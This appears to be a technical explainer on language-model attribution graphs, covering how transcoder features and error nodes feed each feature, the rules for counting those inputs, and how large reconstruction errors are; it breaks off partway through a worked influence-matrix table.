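# How many upstream features feed each feature in a language model's attribution graph

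## What is an attribution graph, and what counts as an input to a feature?

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a language model arrived at its next word on one prompt. Its nodes are the words of the prompt, the candidates for the next word, learned units called features, and leftover parts of the model's computation that nobody can label. Most features stand for something a person can name, such as a surname, a year or the start of an acronym. Each arrow has a number that gives the amount one node added to another. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain neural networks by their internal parts, use these graphs to study how a model adds two numbers or recalls which sport an athlete plays. The method in its current form comes from *Circuit Tracing* (2025), by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic.

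The usefulness of an attribution graph depends a good deal on how many arrows run into each feature. A person can understand a feature by looking at its inputs if five earlier features account for most of its activation. But when a feature depends on a thousand small contributions, the graph may help very little in understanding it, even if the graph is accurate.

### Layers, neurons and features

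A language model of the usual kind, a transformer, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers, a vector, for each token. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer has two parts. Attention heads bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then works on each token's vector separately: its neurons each take a weighted sum of the vector, apply a nonlinear function to the sum and pass on the result. Neither part overwrites the vector. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), write the two steps in roughly this form:

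x_mid = x_pre + (outputs of all attention heads in the layer)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Since both parts only add to the vector, its value at any depth is the token's starting vector, called its embedding, plus everything the layers have added so far. Researchers call this running total the residual stream and say that a layer "reads from" and "writes to" it. After the last layer, the model converts the total into logits, one score for each possible next token.

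Neurons work badly as the nodes of such a diagram. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), a paper on an open-source library for building these graphs, gives two reasons. Neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that one neuron fires on many unrelated concepts, probably because the model has far more concepts to represent than neurons. They are also often non-zero, so it is hard to tell when one is really active.

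A sparse dictionary gets around both problems. It is a small extra network that researchers train on the model's internal vectors while the model itself stays fixed. It takes a vector h from one place in the model and tries to reproduce a vector y at the same place or another:

z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

ŷ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each entry of z is one feature, and its value is the feature's activation. A feature's encoder vector (its row of W_enc) determines what it responds to, and its decoder vector (its column of W_dec) is what it adds to the output when active. The input to f is the feature's pre-activation, and f sets low values to zero, so activations are never negative. The list z is much longer than h, often 32 times longer or more. Training improves reconstruction accuracy while limiting the number of active features, so each token activates only a few of them. People interpret a feature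 by looking at the texts that activate it most.

The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of features active per token. Ameisen and colleagues report an L0 of 88 for a dictionary of 10 million features on a small 18-layer research model, and 235 for one of 30 million features on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Both figures count features across all of a model's layers. Other papers, including Dunefsky's, compute L0 for a dictionary at a single layer, so a lower L0 in one paper doesn't necessarily mean that fewer features are active across the whole model.

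### Why transcoders made inputs countable

The most common sparse dictionaries are sparse autoencoders, or SAEs, which reconstruct the same vector that they take in. An SAE gives readable features, but it doesn't give clean arrows between them. Suppose that one SAE covers the input of an MLP and another covers its output, and a researcher wants to know how much an earlier feature z contributes to a later feature z′. Between the two lie thousands of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. One standard estimate multiplies the earlier feature's activation by a gradient:

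contribution = z × (∂z′/∂y) × (∂y/∂z)

where y is now the output of the MLP. The trouble sits in the last factor. How strongly the MLP's output responds to z depends on which neurons the rest of the input has already switched on, so the factor changes from one text to the next. Before transcoders, researchers worked with this kind of local linear approximation (take the slope of the MLP at one token of one text and treat the MLP as if it were a straight line with that slope) or with direct interventions on the model. Dunefsky and colleagues illustrate the limit with a feature for Polish surnames. An experiment on one text may show that this feature matters for activating some later feature, and leave open whether English surnames would have done the same, or whether there are texts where the Polish surname fires and the later feature stays off.

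Dunefsky and colleagues addressed this by using transcoders, dictionaries that read the MLP's input and predict its output. A transcoder therefore replaces the whole sublayer, including the nonlinearity. Others had proposed transcoders but had not explored them much. Dunefsky and colleagues trained them on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and compared their interpretability with that of SAEs. Rating the features blind, they judged 41 of 50 random transcoder features interpretable, against 38 of 50 from a comparable SAE.

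What matters for counting is where the features sit. A transcoder feature adds its decoder vector to the residual stream after the MLP's nonlinearity, and a later feature applies its encoder vector to the residual stream before the next nonlinearity that concerns it. On the same token, nothing but addition lies on the direct route between them. The contribution is therefore a plain product:

contribution = (activation of the earlier feature) × (its decoder vector · the later feature's encoder vector)

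The first factor depends on the text. The second, called the virtual weight between the two features, is a dot product of two fixed vectors and depends only on the trained weights. Contributions through an attention head are also linear for a given attention strength, because the head applies a fixed linear map to what it moves from one token to another and scales the result by how strongly it attends.

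Transcoders now come in two main designs. In a per-layer transcoder (PLT), each layer has its own dictionary, and its features write only to the output of that layer's MLP; the two equations above describe it, with h as the MLP's input and y as its output. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a feature still reads at one layer but writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. With x(ℓ) for the residual stream at layer ℓ, Ameisen and colleagues define the feature activations as

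a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) x(ℓ))

and the reconstruction of the MLP's output at that layer as

ŷ(ℓ) = W_dec(1→ℓ) a(1) + W_dec(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + W_dec(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and returns zero otherwise. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), the reconstruction at layer 10, for instance, adds up contributions from features at layers 1 to 10, and training fits all layers jointly. A CLT needs many more decoder weights than a per-layer transcoder (PLT) with the same number of features, but one CLT feature can replace a chain of near-identical PLT features in successive layers.

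### From the model to the graph

The simplest way to use a dictionary is to replace the model's MLPs with the dictionary's features. When Ameisen and colleagues did this with their largest dictionary for the 18-layer model, the altered model's most likely next token matched the original's in about half of the test cases. They had chosen prompts where the original was right but less than 80% confident. Small reconstruction errors accumulate from layer to layer, so for work on a single prompt they build a model closer to the original, which they call the local replacement model.

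Hanna and Ameisen (2026) describe the construction for PLTs in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. First they run the prompt through the original model and record its internal values. They then replace each MLP with its transcoder. At every layer and token, they compute the difference between the MLP's output and the transcoder's, and add it back as a constant. The model now behaves on this prompt exactly as the original does, though the constants would be wrong on another prompt. Last, they freeze the remaining nonlinear parts at their recorded values: the attention patterns, which set how strongly each token draws on each earlier one, and the normalisation denominators, which rescale the vector entering each layer. The only nonlinearity left is the one inside each feature. Because the attention patterns are frozen, an input that acts by changing where the model attends no longer shows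 up as an input.

The attribution graph is the list of all direct effects in this local replacement model. It has four types of node.

| Node | What it stands for | Edges in | Edges out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | One token of the prompt | No | Yes |
| Feature | One active feature at one token position | Yes | Yes |
| Error | What the dictionary failed to reconstruct of an MLP's output, at one layer and position | No | Yes |
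| Logit | One candidate for the next token | Yes | No |

For an edge from a source feature s to a target feature t, the weight is

A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

Here a_s is the source's activation on this prompt. The path weight w(s→t) sums over every linear route from the source's decoder vectors to the target's encoder vector, including routes through one or more attention heads. The frozen attention strength multiplies each route through a head, so path weights differ between prompts. The virtual weight is the part that stays in the residual stream, and it depends only on the dictionary. A CLT feature can write at six layers before the target reads, and a single edge combines all six writes. Embedding and error nodes have no activation, so their edge weight is their vector's contribution along the same routes.

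The edges into a feature then add up to its pre-activation h_t:

h_t = A(s₁→t) + A(s₂→t) + … + constant

The constant contains the bias terms. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies the method to image-generating diffusion models, uses the same decomposition. The decomposition is exact as long as the set of active features stays fixed. A single backward pass from the target gives the weights of all the edges that enter it.

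### Adding up one feature's inputs

In a hypothetical example, the prompt is "The pianist sat down at the", the likely next word is "piano", and a feature for keyboard instruments is active at layer 12 on the last token. The numbers below are invented, and a real list would be far longer.

| Source node | Activation | Path weight | Edge weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Musicians" feature, layer 3, on "pianist" | 6.0 | 0.5 | +3.0 |
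| "Sitting down at something" feature, layer 6, on "at" | 4.0 | 0.3 | +1.2 |
| "Meals and restaurants" feature, layer 9, on the last "the" | 2.5 | −0.4 | −1.0 |
| Error node, layer 8, on the last "the" | n/a | n/a | +0.9 |
| Embedding of the last "the" | n/a | n/a | +0.2 |

The five edges sum to 4.3, and a constant of −0.5 brings the pre-activation to 3.8. If the feature's threshold is 1.0, it is active at 3.8. People also sit down at restaurant tables, so the negative edge lowers the total. Activations are never negative, so the minus sign must come from the path weight. The error node adds 0.9 but has no label, so a reader can count it as an input but can't say what it is. The share of input that comes from error nodes varies widely between graphs.

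The number of inputs to the keyboard feature depends on what counts as an input. All five terms are non-zero, so one could say it has five inputs, or four if 0.2 seems too small to count. One could also say it has only one, the musicians feature. Setting that feature to zero and holding everything else fixed lowers the pre-activation to 0.8, which switches the keyboard feature off. No other single removal does this, and removing the restaurant feature raises the pre-activation to 4.8. In a real graph, the sum runs over every active feature at every earlier layer, on the same token and all the tokens before it. Most published graphs show only what remains after pruning, the removal of nodes and edges with little effect on the output.

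The number of edges that enter a node is its in-degree, and the number that leave it is its out-degree. These can be very different for the same feature. The musicians feature, for example, might take nearly all its input from the embedding of "pianist" and feed hundreds of later nodes. An average over the whole graph understates how many inputs a feature has, because it includes embeddings and errors, which receive no edges. If a graph has 600 edges and 100 nodes, 40 of which are embeddings and errors, it averages six edges per node, but the 60 nodes that can have inputs average ten each.

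An edge also covers only the direct effect, the part that reaches the target without passing through another feature. In Ameisen and colleagues' example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Features for the word "Digital" feed features that promote a D in the right position, and these feed a feature for saying "DAG". Along that path, the "Digital" features are indirect inputs to the "DAG" feature, however large their effect on it. Most features of this kind can have both direct and indirect connections to the same target. The word features in this graph also have direct edges to the logit, through attention alone.

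Much of a feature's influence can be indirect, as Hanna and Ameisen found with the open Qwen-3 models. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", the 14-billion-parameter model answers "an", and its graph contains features for the word "accountant", which it hasn't written yet. Where smaller models got such articles wrong, multiplying the activations of features like these by five made "an" much more likely. The effect was much weaker when the researchers held all other features fixed, which left only direct effects. Looking only at the direct edges into the logit for "an" would therefore greatly underestimate the accountant features' influence. In-degree counts only direct inputs, so it suits the question of what sets a feature's value but doesn't measure how much of the earlier computation the feature depends on.

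How to count separate inputs is somewhat arbitrary. A node is a feature at a position, so the same feature on three tokens makes three nodes. In the acronym graph, three separate features are active on "Digital", each for the word in different cases and contexts, and all three have positive edges to the same later nodes. Ameisen and colleagues group them by hand into a "supernode", since all that matters on this prompt is that the word starts with a D. A person would probably count these three inputs as one.

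Dunefsky and colleagues tried to work out what features respond to from their inputs alone, without looking at the text. They picked features at random from the ninth layer of GPT2-small, an early language model. One feature received strong contributions from two first-layer features for semicolons at the current token. Through attention, it also received contributions from features at earlier tokens for years such as 1973, opening brackets and surnames. They guessed that it fires on semicolons inside bracketed citations, and when they checked the texts, "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)" was among the examples that activated it most. Half a dozen inputs were enough to identify the feature, but the search kept only the strongest contributions at each step. The result therefore doesn't show how much of the feature's activation, 11.91 on that semicolon, came from those inputs and how much came from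 the ones the search dropped.

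## How are a feature's inputs counted, and how many are there before pruning?

The search that identified the citation feature kept half a dozen inputs and dropped the rest. Whether the dropped inputs matter depends on how many there are, how large they are and whether they push in the same direction. Researchers use several rules to count inputs, and two reasonable rules can give counts that differ by a factor of a hundred for the same feature.

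### Counting rules

All of the rules start from the edge weights A(s→t) that enter a target feature t. Most of them also need the total absolute input, which ignores signs:

T = |A(s₁→t)| + |A(s₂→t)| + …

The simplest rule counts every source with a non-zero edge weight. Nearly every active node at an earlier layer qualifies, because two vectors with thousands of entries almost never have a dot product of exactly zero, and ordinary attention gives every earlier token at least a little weight. The count therefore mostly reflects how many such nodes there are, and we learn little about the target from it.

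Another rule is to ignore edges below a fixed size. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which applies the method to models that read images as well as text, drops an edge when its absolute weight is below a small constant ε. But features differ in scale. An edge of 0.05 is a quarter of the input to a feature with a total of 0.2 and only a thousandth of the input to one with a total of 50. Dividing each edge by T corrects for this, and one can then count the inputs that supply more than, say, 1% of the total. Ameisen and colleagues do the same division before they prune a graph, so that the absolute inputs to each node sum to 1.

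Both kinds of cutoff apply to each input separately, so they can miss a large group of small inputs. Effective in-degree instead counts how many inputs it takes to explain a fixed share of the total input. At 80%, it is the number of inputs that must be added, starting with the largest in absolute size, for the running total to reach 0.8 × T.

The participation ratio needs no cutoff at all:

PR = T² / (A(s₁→t)² + A(s₂→t)² + …)

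The ratio is n if a feature has n inputs of equal size, and close to 1 if one input is far larger than all the others.

Suppose a feature has 5 inputs of 1.0 and 500 inputs of 0.01. The strong inputs and the weak inputs each add up to 5, so T is 10.

| Rule | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| Non-zero | 505 |
| Larger than 0.1 | 5 |
| Larger than 0.005 | 505 |
| More than 1% of the total | 5 |
| Effective in-degree at 50% | 5 |
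| Effective in-degree at 80% | 305 |
| Effective in-degree at 95% | 455 |
| Participation ratio | 19.8 |

The five strong inputs are exactly enough to reach 50%. Reaching 51% takes ten weak inputs as well, and reaching 80% takes 300. An effective in-degree therefore means very little without its percentage, and a curve over many percentages would be better than any single value. The participation ratio of about 20 means that the input is as concentrated as it would be if twenty equal inputs supplied it, but it doesn't identify twenty particular inputs. If the feature had 1,000 weak inputs instead of 500, the ratio would rise to about 44 and the effective in-degree at 80% to 705, while the count of inputs above 1% would still be 5.

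Another option is to count statistical outliers. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses this rule to describe transcoder features automatically. It computes a feature's virtual weights to all features of an earlier layer and keeps those at least three standard deviations from the mean. The paper states its assumption that a connection is meaningful only if it is much stronger than the others. In the example above, each strong input is about ten standard deviations above the mean, so the outlier rule counts 5 inputs.

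The outlier rule can miscount in two ways. If a feature had 50 equal inputs and no others, none would stand out and the count would be zero. Some weights will also pass the test by chance. In a layer of 16,000 features whose weights followed a bell curve, about 20 would lie more than three standard deviations above the mean even if none of them meant anything. To deal with this, Golimblevskaia and colleagues run the model on each token that the weights point to and keep only the tokens that activate the feature. That works for their purpose, which is to describe the feature, but it doesn't show how much of the feature's input the outliers supply.

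### When weak inputs cancel

All of these counts except the outlier rule ignore signs, which can affect how much the weak inputs add up to. In the example, all 500 weak inputs were positive, so removing them would reduce the feature's total input from 10 to 5. If the feature's threshold were 6 and its constant zero, the strong inputs alone wouldn't activate it.

If 250 of the weak inputs were negative, the absolute total would still be 10 and every number in the table would stay the same. But the weak inputs would add up to zero, so the signed sum would be 5 with or without them. A researcher who saw an effective in-degree of 305 might conclude that the feature depends on hundreds of others, even though five inputs determine its value on this prompt. The cancellation depends on both halves of the weak inputs being active. If a different prompt switched off only the positive half, the sum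 would fall to 2.5.

Exact cancellation is an extreme case. If each of the 500 weak inputs had a random sign, their sum would typically be about 0.01 × √500, or 0.22, either positive or negative. That is 4% of what the strong inputs contribute, compared with 100% when all the signs agree. A long tail of weak inputs can therefore make up a large share of the total absolute input but have little net effect.

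The count also depends on how negative edges are treated. Ameisen and colleagues take absolute values or, as a simpler option, set negative edges to zero when they compute how much nodes influence each other. Setting 250 negative weak inputs to zero lowers T from 10 to 7.5 and the effective in-degree at 80% from 305 to 105. Papers that report a count need to state which treatment they used.

### How many inputs an unpruned graph gives each feature

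Published figures allow a rough estimate of the raw count. The 10-million-feature CLT for the 18-layer model has an L0 of 88. The model's first layer has no MLP, so the dictionary covers 17 layers. If the active features are spread evenly across those layers, each layer has about 5.2 per token.

Consider a feature in the ninth of these layers, active on the twentieth token of a prompt. It can receive input from eight earlier layers and from all twenty tokens up to its own:

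feature sources ≈ 8 layers × 20 tokens × 5.2 ≈ 830

error nodes = 8 layers × 20 tokens = 160

embeddings = 20

That makes about 1,010 inputs. The number grows with the layer and with the position in the prompt, as the same arithmetic gives for other targets:

| Target | Features | Error nodes | Embeddings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer, token 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Ninth layer, token 20 | 830 | 160 | 20 | 1,010 |
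| Last layer, token 20 | 1,660 | 320 | 20 | 2,000 |
| Ninth layer, token 100 | 4,140 | 800 | 100 | 5,040 |

About 50 of the 1,010 inputs to the ninth-layer feature are on its own token (41 features, 8 error nodes and one embedding). The other 95% are on other tokens and can reach it only through attention heads. An attention head usually concentrates on a few tokens, so most of these edges are probably very small. The non-zero count gives them the same weight as the edges from the inputs that activate the feature.

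Ameisen and colleagues observed that edges can run into the millions even for short prompts, and the estimate seems to give the right order of magnitude. Under the same assumptions, a 20-token prompt has 1,760 active feature nodes and about 930,000 edges into them, an average of 530 per feature. The number of edges grows roughly with the square of the prompt's length, so it passes a million at 21 tokens and reaches 3.6 million at 40.

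Claude 3.5 Haiku's dictionary of 30 million features has an L0 of 235. About half of the active features on each token lie at earlier layers than a feature halfway up the model, so on the twentieth token such a feature has around 2,350 feature sources, compared with roughly 880 in the smaller model. The full graph for the same 20 tokens would have more than five million edges, because a higher L0 increases the number of targets as well as sources.

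The weakest assumption is that active features are spread evenly over the layers. This is exactly true for some dictionaries, which keep a fixed number of features active in every layer, but not for those with a JumpReLU, where the number can differ between layers. In a joint replication by five research groups, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues recommend tracking each CLT layer separately during training because the layers can behave very differently. A ninth-layer feature would have more than 830 feature sources if most active features were in the early layers, and fewer if most were in the late layers.

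The raw count also depends on how the researchers trained the dictionary, as much as on the language model itself. Ameisen and colleagues aimed for an L0 (the number of active features per token) in the low hundreds because that gave readable results in their graph viewer. For the Haiku dictionaries, they strengthened the penalty on active features as the dictionary grew, to keep L0 from rising. Lindsey and colleagues advise training with 5 to 10 times as many active features as the final graph should have, then pruning the rest. Someone who wants 20 active features per token after pruning would train for 100 to 200.

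The 1,760 features estimated here for a 20-token prompt fall within the typical range of 600 to 5,000 that *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) gives for graphs before its own selection step. These totals set an upper limit on in-degree, because a feature can't have more feature inputs than there are other features in the graph.

Many graphs are incomplete even before pruning because researchers cap the number of feature nodes to save memory. Hanna and Ameisen computed edges only for the 7,500 feature nodes with the most influence because the rest were unlikely to be important. *CodeCircuit* (2026), which uses attribution graphs of the open model Gemma-2-2B to predict whether generated code is correct, caps the number at 8,192 and skips prompts longer than 550 characters. If a 550-character prompt has around 140 tokens, the cap leaves fewer than 60 features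 per token for the whole model. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) allows up to 100,000 active feature nodes per graph. A cap can remove one of a feature's inputs because it has little effect on the model's answer, even if it has a large effect on that feature.

### Is there a long tail of weak inputs?

Some researchers who train sparse dictionaries think that each feature is slightly sensitive to many earlier features, and that these weak connections can add up to a large effect. If this is right, the example feature with 505 inputs is typical, and a graph that lists only the strong inputs leaves out much of what activates each feature.

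The main reason to expect a tail is that ordinary training does nothing to prevent one. The CLTs of Ameisen and colleagues minimise the reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty, which adds up the following term over all features and layers:

λ × tanh(c × ‖W_dec,i‖ × a_i)

Here a_i is the activation of feature i, ‖W_dec,i‖ is the length of the vector formed by concatenating its decoder vectors, and λ and c are constants. The tanh function levels off at 1, so every clearly active feature adds about the same amount to the penalty, which comes close to counting active features. The penalty doesn't count connections, so a feature whose encoder vector responds a little to hundreds of earlier features adds no more than one whose encoder vector responds to three, as long as both are active equally often.

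Geometry supports the same conclusion. A dictionary of millions of features writes into a residual stream with only thousands of dimensions, so the features can't all be at right angles to one another. As a rough model, suppose decoder and encoder vectors have length 1 and point in random directions in 2,000 dimensions. Their dot products are then typically about 0.02 in size. If the 41 feature sources on the target's own token all had an activation of 1, their absolute inputs would add up to about 0.7, which is more than the 0.5 that a single well-aligned source might supply, but their signed sum would typically be only about 0.14 in size. Chance overlap alone would therefore produce a tail of weak inputs with a large absolute share and a small net effect. The tail would have a large net effect only if its inputs shared the same sign more often than expected by chance.

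The available measurements are better evidence that a tail exists than that it matters. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) measured connections across an MLP by taking the derivative of each feature in an SAE on the MLP's output with respect to each feature in an SAE on its input. With standard SAEs, the derivatives were spread over many more pairs of features than with SAEs trained to have few strong connections. So a dictionary can have sparse activations without having sparse connections. But a derivative measures how much the output would change for a given change in the input, while an edge weight also depends on how active the input is. The comparison also covers all pairs together, so it doesn't give the number of inputs for any one feature.

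Ameisen and colleagues examined the virtual weights of 1,000 features from their addition graphs, sampled equally across layers. Most of the weights were small, as expected if there is a long tail. They also checked which pairs of features were ever active together in about 150 million tokens. Among pairs with the smallest weights, very often fewer than one in ten were ever active together. An inactive source contributes nothing, so most of these weak connections would be absent from any particular prompt's graph.

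*Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) comes closer to measuring effective in-degree, although it measures attribution to the model's output. It studies predictions about demographic groups, sorting each layer's features by absolute attribution and computing how much of the layer's total the largest ones carry. In most layers, the top 100 features carried 75% to 85%, and the next 100 typically added only 5 to 10 percentage points. In the earliest layer, the top 100 carried only about 30%. Outside that layer, the top features seem to carry most of the attribution, while many others each carry a little. Even 100 features per layer is a lot for someone reading a graph, since a model with 20 layers would have 2,000. An output may also draw on far more features than a single feature in the middle of the model does, so we can't assume these numbers apply to a feature's inputs.

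Results on whole circuits are mixed as well. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes work by Marks and colleagues on how the small model Pythia-70M makes verbs agree with their subjects. About 100 feature nodes accounted for most of the model's behaviour, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half of it. No node in a circuit of 100 can have more than 99 inputs from within the circuit, so if the circuit accounts for most of the behaviour, the thousands of features outside it can't be essential to that behaviour. However, the circuits that people interpreted were smaller and had a faithfulness of 0.21, meaning that they reproduced about a fifth of the behaviour, so the nodes they left out clearly mattered when taken together. These results show how many nodes a task needs but not how many inputs each node has, since a circuit of 100 nodes could consist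 of features with three inputs each or with fifty.

Golimblevskaia and colleagues take the opposite view of the tail. They say that a feature has only a few contributors on each text because activations are sparse. To find out whether a feature responds to several different patterns, they collect its contributors on up to 100 sampled texts and group the texts by shared contributors. Their claim can't be true of non-zero inputs, given the estimate of about 1,000 for a mid-layer feature in a fairly short text. It may well be true of the inputs they keep, since they select significant contributions and then discard any that appear in too small a fraction of the texts. That procedure would also give a short list for the feature with 505 inputs, so the short lists aren't evidence that the tail is small.

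### Inputs near the activation threshold

A small input can decide whether a feature is active if the feature is close to its threshold. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, tested how often this happens in five pairs of public SAEs on small Pythia models, each pair covering one layer and the next. These SAEs use a TopK rule, which keeps the k features with the largest positive pre-activations and sets the others to zero. Most of them have 32,768 features and a k of 16.

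Setting a single active feature to zero changed the set of active features at the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. Lowering it by only a tenth changed the set in 19% to 25%. This happens because many inactive features sit just below the cutoff. The closest was typically 0.008 to 0.018 below it, in residual stream units, so a small change was enough to activate it.

These figures don't test the long-tail claim. The feature Li removed was one of only 16 active features, so it was hardly part of a tail, and a change in any of 32,768 features counted as a change in the active set. The percentages could be just as high if a typical active feature depended on only two or three inputs. The figures do show that small inputs can have large effects on features near the cutoff. When the set changed, the features that switched on or off accounted for 73% to 84% of the total squared change in activations.

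The size of this effect depends heavily on the activation rule. In a pair of SAEs with a plain ReLU, which keeps every positive value, removing one feature moved another feature across zero in 69% of cases, but the features that crossed accounted for only 5% of the squared change. A ReLU feature that has just switched on starts near zero, whereas a TopK feature jumps from zero to roughly the cutoff. JumpReLU features also jump when they cross their thresholds, so they may behave more like TopK features.

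A standard attribution graph has nodes only for active features, so if one small negative input keeps a feature just below its threshold, neither the feature nor that input to it appears. In a TopK dictionary, a feature can also switch off because another feature in the same layer overtakes it, even though its own pre-activation hasn't changed. Whether the feature is active therefore depends on its competitors as well as its inputs, but the edges into it add up only to its own pre-activation, so a count of those edges leaves out the competitors.

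### What a proper measurement would report

Nobody seems to have published the distribution of inputs per feature in unpruned attribution graphs, whether as effective in-degrees, participation ratios or lists of edge weights for a representative sample of features. Researchers often have the data, however. For example, *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) computes the in-degree of every node and the average degree of every graph to help describe how a model answers from retrieved documents. But it uses in-degree as one of several measures of a graph's shape, and the measure doesn't distinguish a feature with five strong inputs from one that also has a tail of weak inputs. Dunefsky and colleagues also had exact contributions before their search discarded the weaker ones.

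A useful study would start with a random sample of active features from many layers, token positions and prompts. Choosing only features with a strong influence on the output could bias the result, since those features may also have unusual inputs. For each feature, the study would record all incoming edges before any cap or pruning, and report the effective in-degree at several percentages, such as 50%, 80%, 90% and 95%. Medians and ranges by layer would be more informative than one overall average, because the raw count runs from 20 in the first layer to about 2,000 in the last for the same token. The study would also need to report error nodes separately, because a single error node can stand for any number of features the dictionary did not learn.

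The study would also have to keep each input's sign. For example, it could add the inputs back in order of size and count how many it takes for the feature to pass its threshold and stay above it.

In the all-positive example with a threshold of 6, it takes 106 inputs to pass the threshold. The five strong inputs bring the sum to 5, a hundred weak ones bring it to 6, and one more takes it past 6. With the same inputs and a threshold of 4.5, the five strong ones would be enough.

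Repeating the calculation with randomly rotated encoder vectors would help to interpret the tail, because it would measure how much weak input comes from overlap alone. If real features had a similar tail that mostly cancelled, it would be reasonable to treat the tail as noise. If their weak inputs added up to much more than those of the rotated vectors, that would be the first direct evidence for the long-tail claim.

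Such a study wouldn't need complete graphs or much memory. Sampling 1,000 features would take 1,000 backward passes, one per feature. In the 18-layer model, the list of inputs for a mid-layer feature on the twentieth token would have about 1,000 entries.

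## How much of a feature's input comes from error terms?

About 160 of those 1,000 entries would be error nodes, one for each of the eight earlier layers on each of the twenty tokens. Since an error node has no inputs of its own, a reader can't trace the computation back past it. It also counts as one input, whether it contains a single feature that the dictionary never learned, fifty of them, or features that the dictionary learned but activated too weakly.

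Error terms can change the count a great deal. Suppose a feature has four feature inputs of 4.0, 2.0, 1.0 and 1.0, and an error node adds another 2.0. A perfect dictionary would replace the error with features, but the graph doesn't show how many. The table gives the effective in-degree for three possibilities.

| What the error node contains | Inputs at 80% | Inputs at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| One missing feature of +2.0 | 3 | 4 |
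| Twenty missing features of +0.1 each | 4 | 14 |
| Two missing features of +5.0 and −3.0 | 4 | 5 |

In the last case, the graph doesn't show the feature's largest input. The known features supply exactly 80% of the absolute input in this graph, so any effective in-degree with a threshold above 80% must count the error node as if it were a feature. A researcher could leave out errors and take percentages of the feature input alone, but the count would then ignore a fifth of the feature's total input.

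Error nodes have no inputs only because the method treats them as constants. In the language model, the error depends on the MLP's input, which depends on earlier features. Li measured the effect of treating the error as constant in graphs built from SAEs. After changing one feature, Li gave the next layer's features their exact new activations but kept the reconstruction error from before the change. The predicted change in the logits was still off by 0.269 on average. When Li also updated the error, the discrepancy almost disappeared. Some of the effect of earlier features therefore passes through the error, and the graph has no edges for it. Li's SAEs are very sparse, which probably makes their errors larger than those of a typical transcoder.

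### How large the errors are

The largest dictionaries of Ameisen and colleagues had a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5% on the 18-layer model and 21.7% on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Papers usually compute this figure by dividing the squared length of the error by the squared length of the MLP's output. But an edge weight grows with the length of the error vector, not its square. If the two figures follow the usual convention, the error vectors are roughly 34% and 47% as long as the MLP outputs (√0.115 and √0.217), so an error of 11.5% could supply much more than 11.5% of a feature's input.

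Error terms could also supply much less of a feature's input, because the edge weight depends on the error vector's direction as well as its length. An error vector at right angles to a feature's encoder vector adds nothing to that feature on the same token, however long it is. Reconstruction error is averaged over all directions, so it doesn't measure the error in the one direction that affects a given feature.

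Errors also differ widely between layers. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes several CLTs with 32,768 features per layer, trained on Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 36 layers. It reports the fraction of variance unexplained, the squared error divided by the variance of the MLP's output. In a CLT with ten active features at every layer, this fraction was about 5% to 12% in the first few layers, over 40% in layers 15 to 19 and under 4% in the last layer. A feature in the twentieth layer therefore reads from the residual stream just after the worst-reconstructed MLPs have written to it.

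Their proposed remedy, Cross-Layer TopK, lets the number of features vary by layer. It multiplies each feature's activation by the combined length of its decoder vectors, ranks a token's features from all layers together and keeps the 360 highest-scoring ones, which is still an average of ten per layer. During training, the dictionary came to use 12 to 14 features in most of layers 10 to 22 and fewer than one in the last layer. Unexplained variance fell by 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points in layers 15 to 19 but rose in the last nine layers, and the overall average only fell from 27.64% to 27.07%.

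Larger dictionaries reduce the error slowly, and are unlikely to eliminate error nodes on their own. Zhuo and colleagues found that doubling the number of features lowered the unexplained variance by about 11%, and doubling the number of active features lowered it by about 9%. They tested only a fourfold range of each. If these trends held well beyond that range, halving the unexplained variance would take about 75 times as many features, or about 200 times as many active ones.

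### Measuring influence over many steps

Reconstruction error is a property of the dictionary, but measuring how much errors contribute to an answer requires tracing the graph's edges, including indirect paths. For example, an error at layer 2 might activate a feature at layer 5 that then activates one at layer 9.

Ameisen and colleagues do this with an influence matrix. They first take the absolute value of each edge weight and divide it by the target's total absolute input T_t:

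Â(t, s) = |A(s→t)| / T_t

The inputs to each node now sum to 1. The influence along a two-step route is the product of its two normalised edges, and the total over all such routes is the sum of these products for every possible middle node. Multiplying the matrix Â by itself does exactly this, so Â² contains all two-step influences, Â³ all three-step influences and so on. The influence matrix adds them together:

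B = Â + Â² + Â³ + …

The sum comes to an end because edges only run forwards, so no path can be longer than the graph is deep. It also has a shortcut. Let I be the identity matrix, which plays the role of the number 1 in matrix multiplication. Multiplying (I − Â) by (I + Â + Â² + …) gives I, because all the other terms cancel. The second bracket equals I + B, so

B = (I − Â)⁻¹ − I

A single matrix inversion therefore gives the influence of every node on every other node.

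One can think of B as describing a random walk that starts at the logit. At each node, the walk steps back to one of that node's inputs, with probability equal to the normalised edge weight, until it reaches a node without inputs. The entry of B for the logit and a node s is the probability that the walk passes through s. If a graph has several logits, Ameisen and colleagues average over them, weighting each by its probability as the next token.

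The next table shows the calculation on a five-node graph, a simplified version of the pianist example with new invented numbers. Each row is a target, with raw edge weights first and normalised weights in brackets.

| Target | Embedding of "pianist" | Error node | "Musicians" feature | "Keyboard" feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
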